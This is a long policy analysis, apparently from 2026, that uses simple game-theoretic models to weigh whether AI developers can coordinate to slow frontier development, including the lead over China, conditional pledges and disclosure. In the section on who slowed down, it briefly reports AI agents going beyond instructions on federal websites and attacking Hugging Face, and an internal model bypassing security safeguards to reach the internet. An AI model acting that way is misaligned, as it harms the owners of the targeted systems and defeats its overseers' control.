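It is hard to judge a leading developer's motives when it asks for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company behind Anthropic could read that as a rule that keeps Anthropic ahead. The technology investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that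 suit the companies they govern (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Voluntary restraint is a fair test of sincerity, but a sincere leader can fail it, because it may expect to lose its position by slowing alone and so prefer a rule that binds everyone.

Formal work on unequal developers has not settled which effect is stronger. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, gave each developer its own computing power and expertise and let it choose how much to share. Each one gains from a common pool of knowledge and loses ξ for every unit of capability its rivals have. Cooperation can last if

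β > γ + ξ/μ

where β is how fast sharing adds to the common pool, μ is what a unit of that pool is worth to each developer, and γ is how much sharing speeds up a developer's own progress. If ξ is 0.2, μ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, then β has to exceed 0.5. Greater rivalry raises this requirement, as r does in the six-developer game.

Rivalry can also support cooperation in Young's model. A separate condition sets a minimum for ξ, because developers that care little about their rivals' progress have little to fear from being shut out. Cooperation therefore requires enough rivalry to make exclusion a deterrent, but not so much that developers no longer benefit from sharing. Young only sketches the proof, and neither condition depends on a developer's computing power or expertise. The model starts with a leader and followers but treats them alike in the decision to cooperate. The simple comparison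 between speed limits and ceilings is probably a better guide to which developers will refuse which rule.

The record only loosely fits the idea that developers who are behind stay outside coalitions so they can catch up. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both signed the White House accord in September 2026, though neither is usually ranked ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the accord calls for controls and audits and does not limit the speed of development, so signing did not commit them to staying behind.

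### The lead over China as a budget

American developers can at least negotiate with one another under a single government, but they can't do so with Chinese developers. Amodei's argument of September 2026 depends on that difference. As part of a wider plan for slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

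The arithmetic is simple. Let L be the lead, measured in months of progress at full speed. If members of a coalition develop AI at a fraction s of full speed while the outsiders continue at full speed, the outsiders gain 1 − s months of progress every month. The lead lasts

L/(1 − s) months

A six-month lead lasts twelve months at half speed.

| Members' speed | Three-month lead lasts | Six-month lead lasts | Nine-month lead lasts |
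|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Nine tenths | 30 months | 60 months | 90 months |

Members with a six-month lead can give up six months of progress in total before rivals catch up, whether they stop for half a year or slow down by a tenth for five years. If a government insists on staying three months ahead, they can give up only three. Returning to full speed afterwards stops the lead from shrinking further but doesn't restore what was lost.

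How much of its lead a developer loses depends on how much the coalition requires. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety measures under serious discussion would cost American developers perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while they have a tenfold advantage in computing power. If members work at 98 percent of full speed and their rivals at full speed, a six-month lead lasts 25 years. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to refuse to test models and publish the results, but a much stronger reason to refuse to halve the pace of development.

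A developer that slows down may also lose less progress than the formula assumes, because rushing causes delays. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) pointed to OpenAI, which lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If such setbacks would have held a developer to 90 percent of its theoretical speed, cutting to 50 percent gives up less than half its real progress.

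What a developer loses by slowing down also depends on what happens once its lead is used up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If being a month behind does little harm, coalition members can slow down by slightly more than their lead. If the first developer to automate AI research pulls away from everyone else, as some people expect, a month could be decisive. Much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from different assumptions about how much a small lead matters, which no estimate of the present gap can settle.

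### How large the gap is

Most estimates compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the United States and China because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it is imperfect because some American companies publish their models' weights and some Chinese companies don't.

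*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap on its index of model capability had averaged four months since January 2026. By those estimates, American developers could run at half speed for six to eight months before losing their lead.

Other measures give longer or shorter leads. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers can train towards public tests, on purpose or by accident. A developer with a ten-month lead could work at half speed for twenty months before open models caught up.

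The measured gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best American model depended heavily on the test. Willison reported that on its release in October, Kimi scored 55 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the best American model. The company then revised the index, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions. Kimi fell from fourth place to twelfth on the new version, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). In early October, the state-run newspaper China Daily had put China's gap with the US at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

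All these figures describe released models. If an American developer keeps a stronger model for its own use, its real lead is longer than the figures show. A Chinese developer could be doing the same, so the figures may overstate or understate the lead.

### Copying, theft and chips

In their December 2026 essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. To estimate it, they separate the capability that Chinese developers build with their own chips, talent and data from the capability those developers derive from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

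The formula can include their distinction if f is the outsiders' speed as a fraction of the members' full speed. The lead then lasts L/(f − s) months, or indefinitely if f is no greater than s. The table assumes an initial lead of six months (L = 6) and members working at half speed (s = 0.5), and its values of f are invented.

| What the outsiders do | Their speed, f | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
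| Keep up full speed | 1 | 12 months |
| Steal a model worth three months of progress, then keep up full speed | 1 | 6 months |
| Copy enough to go faster than the members' full speed | 1.25 | 8 months |
| Lose a quarter of their speed to chip controls | 0.75 | 24 months |
| Lose half their speed or more to chip controls | 0.5 or less | Indefinitely |

Theft damages a developer's lead immediately. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or copy the methods behind them, and argues that slowing down would buy time to secure the laboratories. A coalition that slows down to improve security could therefore end up with a longer lead, although a company has to pay for that security before it sees any benefit.

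Distillation is harder to assess because it speeds up a follower but also makes it dependent on the leader's new models. Suppose that 40 percent of Chinese developers' progress comes from new American models and the other 60 percent from their own work. If American developers drop to half speed, the copied part also halves, and Chinese progress falls to 80 percent of full speed (60 + 20). A six-month lead then lasts 20 months instead of 12. *America First* makes this argument without numbers, saying that coordination among American developers would probably also slow open models elsewhere, but it describes the argument as speculation. The slowdown might take time to appear because a follower can keep learning from existing models after new ones stop arriving.

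*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), collects evidence of copying. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese companies Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which is roughly what one would expect if its progress depended on the leader's. But these are Anthropic's own allegations, and SCSP notes that catching up doesn't prove that copying was the cause. SCSP's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index narrowing from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 that November. Chinese engineers also made real advances in the same period.

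Like Anthropic, MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments. Those commitments concern dangerous models and don't forbid members from copying one another, so a developer can belong to a coalition and still erode a rival's lead by copying it.

Chip controls work through f. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and RAND judged in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the controls had substantially slowed Chinese progress despite long delays in closing loopholes. The difference in computing power is large. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times more on computing power in a year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

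Parrack considers chips the main American advantage, and a more durable one than a few months' lead in research. Parrack puts the national advantage in chips at about nine to one, and that of one leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Because more chips bring diminishing returns, the American laboratory's research might be only about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. It could then slow to 53 percent of its full speed without losing ground to the Chinese laboratory.

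If that had been true over the past two years, Chinese developers would have fallen much further behind than they did. Copying and more efficient methods presumably made up some of the difference. But Parrack's argument is partly about the future. As AI models do more of the research themselves, extra chips act more like extra researchers. The 53 percent figure may become accurate even if it was too low in the past, but it would be reckless to set a pace by it before the gap visibly starts to widen.

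In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, both of which would lengthen the American lead over China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported similar calls in July. With a longer lead, American developers would lose less by holding back. These policies also protect Anthropic from low-priced competitors, so the company would have commercial reasons to support them even if it never intended to slow down.

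US export controls give Chinese developers a reason to distrust a joint slowdown. Amodei proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping those controls. A Chinese company that accepted an equal speed limit on those terms would agree to stay behind, with fewer chips, for as long as the agreement lasted. Like any follower, it has more to gain from a ceiling, or from an agreement that includes access to chips.

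### What Chinese developers have joined

Some Chinese developers have joined safety coalitions. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the seventeen, although neither has joined any of the five coalitions with American members. The domestic commitments include testing models for dangerous behaviour and being more open about safety, similar to what American companies promised the White House in 2023.

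A separate Chinese coalition could add a good deal of safety, as two coalitions of three did in the basic game, but it wouldn't remove the rivalry. A developer that left either coalition of three would gain r from each of the other five, so both coalitions fail as soon as r is above zero. Each side would need some assurance about the other, which probably requires their governments to be involved.

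The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not limit how fast either side develops AI. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and announced the accord with American companies. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley had argued that month that slowing down would only let China catch up, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having similar doubts about the pace.

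China's main proposal for international cooperation predates the summit and has a different purpose. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other international bodies and agreements. They found that the organization would admit any sovereign state and put development first, especially wider access to AI for countries that lack it. Safety is among its stated principles, but in June 2026 it still had no specified budget, secretariat or voting rules. An organization devoted to helping countries catch up is an unlikely place to negotiate limits on the pace of AI progress, because those limits could keep the countries that are behind from catching up.

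A developer can take precautions without joining a coalition. Moonshot is in none of the five coalitions, but it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This probably reduced the model's capability somewhat in a field where customers value it, although Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists software security among its strengths.

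Moonshot had also promised to let anyone download the model. For an open model, leaving material out of training makes more sense as a precaution than teaching the model to refuse requests, because people who download it can often train the refusals away. Outsiders in the six-developer game also supply one unit of safety each, because doing that much is in their own interest. Moonshot's decision looks like the same kind of effort. A coalition that included Moonshot would be useful only if it got the company to do more.

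## Promises to act only if others do

A developer that fears losing ground to its rivals can make a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down that takes effect only if named rivals slow down too. The developer gives up nothing while the others refuse, and if every developer makes such a promise and keeps it, they all slow down together. The leaders of several American developers spoke in roughly these terms in 2026. How credible their statements are depends on what each company would do once its rivals had slowed down.

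### Two views of the race

In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by being careless whatever its rivals do. If it knew for certain that they would all be careful for the next year, it would use that year to overtake them. In an assurance game, a developer is careless only because it fears that its rivals will be, so with the same knowledge it would happily be careful too. Askell and colleagues considered both possibilities in 2019. One of their five conditions for cooperation, that a company gains little by taking advantage of the others, roughly separates the two games.

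The six-developer game is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer does best by supplying one unit of effort, however much the others supply. This result follows from the assumption that efforts add up. Safety might instead depend on the least careful developer, for example if a terrorist who wants help with a weapon uses whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Suppose that, in this case, each unit of the lowest effort is worth 6 to every developer.

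| | Efforts add up | Safety depends on the least careful |
|---|---|---|
| All six supply 6 units | Each earns 18 | Each earns 18 |
| All six supply 1 unit | Each earns 5.5 | Each earns 5.5 |
| One supplies 1 unit, five supply 6 | The one earns 30.5, the others 13 | The one earns 5.5, the others −12 |

The payoffs in the two cases are the same as long as all six developers do the same thing, but they differ when one developer cuts its effort. If efforts add up, that developer gains 12.5 by cutting, so being sure that the other five will keep up their effort only assures it of the 30.5 payoff if it cuts. If safety depends on the least careful developer, it loses 12.5 by cutting, so being sure of the others is enough reason to keep up its own effort.

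Near-certainty may be hard to get, though. A developer that supplies 6 units ends up with −12 if even one rival supplies 1. It should supply 6 only if it sees a greater than 58 percent chance that all five others will do the same. If the others decide independently, it has to be about 90 percent sure of each one.

In practice, published research on controlling AI systems adds up across companies, while safeguards against misuse may be only as good as the weakest ones on the market. A developer that defects also wins customers, and if those are worth more than 12.5 to it, the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute is therefore about how the gains from winning compare with the shared danger. Someone who expects a careless race to end in catastrophe will tend to see an assurance game, while an investor sees a prisoner's dilemma.

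Developers' statements about their own motives don't settle which game they are in. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company steers its research towards AI that improves itself because that is the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki added that this didn't mean that greatly speeding up research was the right thing for the field to do collectively. A company in either game could say the same, since in both it races when its rivals race.

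A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used numbers to illustrate Anthropic's position. In the commenter's example, a company believes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if it wins the race but 60 percent if a rival does, so it has good reason not to stop alone. Whether it would stop if everyone else did depends on the chance of a good outcome when everybody goes slowly, which the commenter didn't specify. If that chance were 90 percent, the company would prefer a joint slowdown even to winning, and assurance that the others would stop would be enough for it to stop too. If the chance were 70 percent, it would rather race past rivals that had stopped.

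### Nothing starts until everyone joins

Developers can write the condition into the agreement itself. Suppose efforts add up, as in the original game, and the six developers agree that nothing takes effect until all of them have joined. If one refuses, there is no coalition and everyone earns 5.5. If all six join, everyone earns 18. All six joining is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by changing its own decision while the others keep to theirs. Joining is also safe, because a developer that signs when others don't still earns 5.5, the same as if it had refused. It therefore doesn't need to be 90 percent sure that each of the others will join.

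The same problem weakens both a promise to act only if others do and a threat to disband when a member leaves. If one developer refuses, the other five earn 13.5 each if they waive their own rule and act anyway, but only 5.5 each if they give up. The holdout can therefore expect them to go ahead, which would leave it with 25.5.

The threat to give up needn't be certain to work. Let π be the probability that the other five go ahead anyway. A developer that refuses can expect

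25.5π + 5.5(1 − π)

This is less than 18 only if π is below 0.625, so the others have to convince it that there is more than a 37.5 percent chance they would abandon the agreement. The chance needed is slightly lower if the rule requires fewer members.

| Members required | Each earns if enough join | The others each earn by going ahead one short | The refuser then earns | Chance of giving up needed to deter refusal |
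|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 13.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 | None |

A lower minimum has its own drawback, which is that every developer would like to be the one the others can do without.

Rivalry makes the threat more believable, although it broke up the coalition of three. If each member loses r to each outsider, five developers that go ahead without the sixth earn 13.5 − r each. Once r is above 8, that is less than the 5.5 they would each earn by giving up, so they would give up. Nobody could then refuse and count on the rest to carry on, so a rule that required all six would hold. An r of 8 is very large in a game where 0.125 was enough to break up a pair, but a race that decided who controlled the technology might be that fierce. "We will slow down, but only if everyone does" is thus most credible when it comes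 from a company that would be ruined if it slowed down alone. Rivalry also raises the reward for signing and then cheating.

Countries have used such rules in treaties. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, could take effect only once it had 55 parties, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, the largest emitter, pulled out in 2001. The others went ahead without it, as the game predicts, and the treaty came into force in 2005 after Russia's ratification met the emissions threshold. For AI developers, too, a minimum based on coverage would make more sense than one based on the number of companies, because five small companies cannot make up for the absence of a leading one.

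### Penalties for broken promises

A minimum-participation rule gets developers to sign, but in a prisoner's dilemma each signatory still gains by breaking its promise. Han and colleagues, whose model of a race between two developers appeared in the last section, studied penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). They first modeled punishing every developer that skipped precautions. In their model, this backfires when the risk of disaster is low, because two fast developers then earn more than two careful ones and the punishment mostly holds back useful work. They then let developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to be careful, and punished only those that broke it. The voluntary scheme did well in every version of the race they considered, whether the other developers or an institution did the punishing.

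The conditions are demanding. The race must be short, the agreement must be binding, and someone must detect and punish any breach. The race also has only two developers, so an agreement needs both. With six developers, a penalty on signatories solves only part of the problem. A member of the full coalition gains 12.5 by cheating, so any fine above 12.5 deters it. But a developer that never signs gains 7.5 if the others go ahead, and it owes no fine. The promises AI developers made in 2026 had no such penalties in any case. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", which suggests that the main consequence of breaking it would be embarrassment.

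### Statements before September 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, said it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. No leading developer came closer that year to a conditional promise to stop. However, an expectation is weaker than a promise, and the condition may never be met, since nobody yet had a way to verify that a rival had paused. Improve the News Foundation left the condition out of its headline, "Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development", whereas The Decoder described a call for the option to pause. Days after Anthropic's call, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when one was needed.

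At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which is probably why so many could sign.

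Support for the open letter varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3 percent) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (2 percent). Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. SpaceX was notably absent. Anthropic backed the letter as a company. OpenAI said more cautiously that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

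A petition like this could matter a lot in an assurance game, but it would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company already knows what it will do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help to establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately favoured slowing down could now see that hundreds of people at rival companies felt the same. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. But employees don't set their companies' pace, and an engineer's signature is weak evidence of what a board would do if its company had a lead to protect.

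### The essay of 12 September and the replies

Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI alone decides when withholding is needed. Pachocki also expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed six days later and proposed a plan in three steps. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did, by promising to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, required other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third required authoritarian governments to join as well.

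The replies came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and had deliberately stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work. None of the three named a speed, a date or a condition that would oblige his company to act.

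Altman made a firmer commitment over the following days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would admit outside evaluators as well, and that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. He also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

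Sacks issued his dare to OpenAI and Anthropic late the same Saturday. In effect, he was asking them to act rather than promise to act if others did. If they had declined, outsiders would have learned little about which game the companies were in, since a developer in either game would refuse to slow down alone.

### Who actually slowed down

OpenAI was the first to stop, though not in response to Sacks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company halted training of its newest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) linked the delay to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI had also stopped in July, after its agents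 attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to need to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI did carry out these pauses, and it did not make them conditional on what other developers did. The basic game explains them fairly well without any coalition, because a developer whose own agents are breaking into websites has private reasons to pause and fix the agents.

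Agreeing on a joint slowdown proved harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expresses doubt that all the frontier developers would agree on how to slow down together.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that it would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*,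 Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic did not require other developers to act first, which makes this the clearest case of a leading developer giving something up unprompted.

OpenAI published an essay that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). Google's position was less clear. 凤凰网科技's *美国巨头"摔杯为号"！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026) cited a Financial Times report from the previous day in which Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu,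 attributed the faster pace of its releases partly to AI that helps develop AI. Hassabis's endorsement in September had not included a promise, so the faster pace did not break one.

The table sorts the main statements and actions on the pace of AI development. It leaves out the White House accord, which all five companies signed and which does not limit that pace.

| Developer | Endorsed | Promised if others act too | Did, or promised regardless of others |
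|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees' statement (July) | Would expect to pause if others verifiably did (June) | Outside evaluators (September); six-week delay and 14-day waiting period (November) |
| OpenAI | Pacing at some future point (July); pacing the frontier (September) | None known; proposed shared limits (November) | Training pauses after incidents (July, September); outside evaluators (September) |
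| Google | The direction of Amodei's plan (September) | None known | None known |
| SpaceX | Amodei's essay (September) | None known | None known |
| Meta | Senior researchers signed as individuals (July) | None known | None known |

Even Anthropic's conditional promise looks less solid than it did in June. In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The June statement still stands if a pause is only infeasible, though its condition is unlikely to be met. But if Amodei thinks a pause would be undesirable even with everyone taking part, the condition seems to serve no purpose.

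### What the delay was worth

Amodei considered a six-week delay very substantial, since American frontier developers are seldom more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated a much smaller effect. The model used by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one large training run but did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to the next model continued.

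Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. The new model may reach customers roughly six weeks later, which is what a competitor cares about, while the world gets two or three days of extra time. A delay could therefore lose Anthropic a fair amount of business and add very little safety, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that other companies will copy it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect a heavy loss, although share prices move for many reasons.

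Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. Another commenter on the forum post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower. That seems fair, but it depends on employees who know the original schedule and are willing to talk.

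The second measure announced in November may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that maintaining this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

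Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a regulator able to extend the wait. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment, and one four to six times as long if its competitors must do the same. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint depends on what others do.

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock estimated that even the longer wait, of 60 days, would buy only about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day offer to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

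Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious. It would then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. This makes sense as a first step in an assurance game, because a visible first move removes one of the doubts that keep the others racing, but in a prisoner's dilemma the United States would give up some of its lead and get nothing in return. The size of that lead limits how long it could pause while finding out which game it was in.

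### Clauses that release a company when rivals go ahead

A developer can also reverse the condition, taking precautions by default but allowing itself to relax them if a rival goes ahead without any. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

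The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic used in 2025 contained a similar clause. If a rival passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Some precautions it had previously promised to take became proposals for the whole industry.

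Such clauses can deter departures as well as provide excuses. Suppose one developer leaves the full coalition in the six-developer game. The other five would do best for themselves by supplying 5 units each, which would give the leaver a payoff of 25.5. If they cut back to 3.5 units each, the leaver gets 18, the same as it had as a member, so it gains nothing by leaving. The cut lowers each remaining member's payoff by 1.125, whereas abandoning the agreement altogether would lower it by 8, so the partial cut is a more believable threat.

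But the threat will not work on a developer that was never going to join, perhaps because it is in another country and sells mainly on price. If American companies loosen their safeguards in response, they make everyone less safe without changing what that developer does.

If safety depends on the least careful developer, the others limit their losses by relaxing too. When five developers keep supplying 6 units while the sixth supplies 1, each of the five gets a payoff of −12, but they would each get 5.5 by dropping to 1 themselves. Anthropic's old reasoning about its small contribution to the risk fits this case. In this case, a single careless company can also bring the whole industry down to its own level. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival limits the decline, but this helps only if the extra care still protects someone.

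Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, and a company under commercial pressure has an interest in finding that they aren't. Pachocki wants to turn the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy into safety standards that developers everywhere must meet, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. A rival that went ahead without safeguards would then be breaking a rule, and its competitors would have less reason to drop their own.

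## Secrecy, disclosure and hidden breaches

A rival could meet Anthropic's condition of a verifiable pause only by letting someone see its training runs, which AI developers guard closely. Secrecy affects the decision to join a coalition in two ways. Membership may expose the methods that give a company its edge, and the participation condition includes this loss. Secrecy also lets a member break the rules unseen, which makes everyone's promises less credible. The compliance condition requires that a member be better off keeping the rules than secretly breaking them.

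It is hard to solve both problems at once, because an inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat also exposes an honest member's secrets.

### What members have to reveal

Coalitions ask members for several kinds of information, and some of it is much more useful to a rival than the rest.

| Information | Why a coalition wants it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | To judge how dangerous a model is | Learn how strong the model is and where it is weak |
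| Incidents | To help others avoid the same failure | Win over worried customers, but learn little about how to build a better model |
| Unreleased models | To catch dangers that arise before release | Time its own releases and copy what works |
| Security practice | To keep models from being stolen | Very little, though a thief could use it |

Information about how a company does its research is probably the most sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

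A developer can limit the damage from disclosure by sharing its secrets with an outside evaluator instead of its rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Except where noted in the report, none of the redacted information mattered to METR's conclusions. Four competitors can therefore share secrets with the same evaluator and still let it publish useful findings.

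Developers do have to trust the evaluator. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. But an organization that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

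Young proposes using cryptography so that developers need to reveal less. Before a large training run, a developer would publish a coded commitment to its plans, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents it cannot change later. Afterwards, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that its model stayed within the registered size without revealing the design. Such a proof covers only registered runs, so inspectors would still need a way to find unregistered ones.

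### When silence is a bad sign

If a developer refuses to reveal how safe its work is, outsiders may assume the worst. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why that can be reasonable. When a seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost, buyers treat silence as bad news, and all but the worst sellers disclose.

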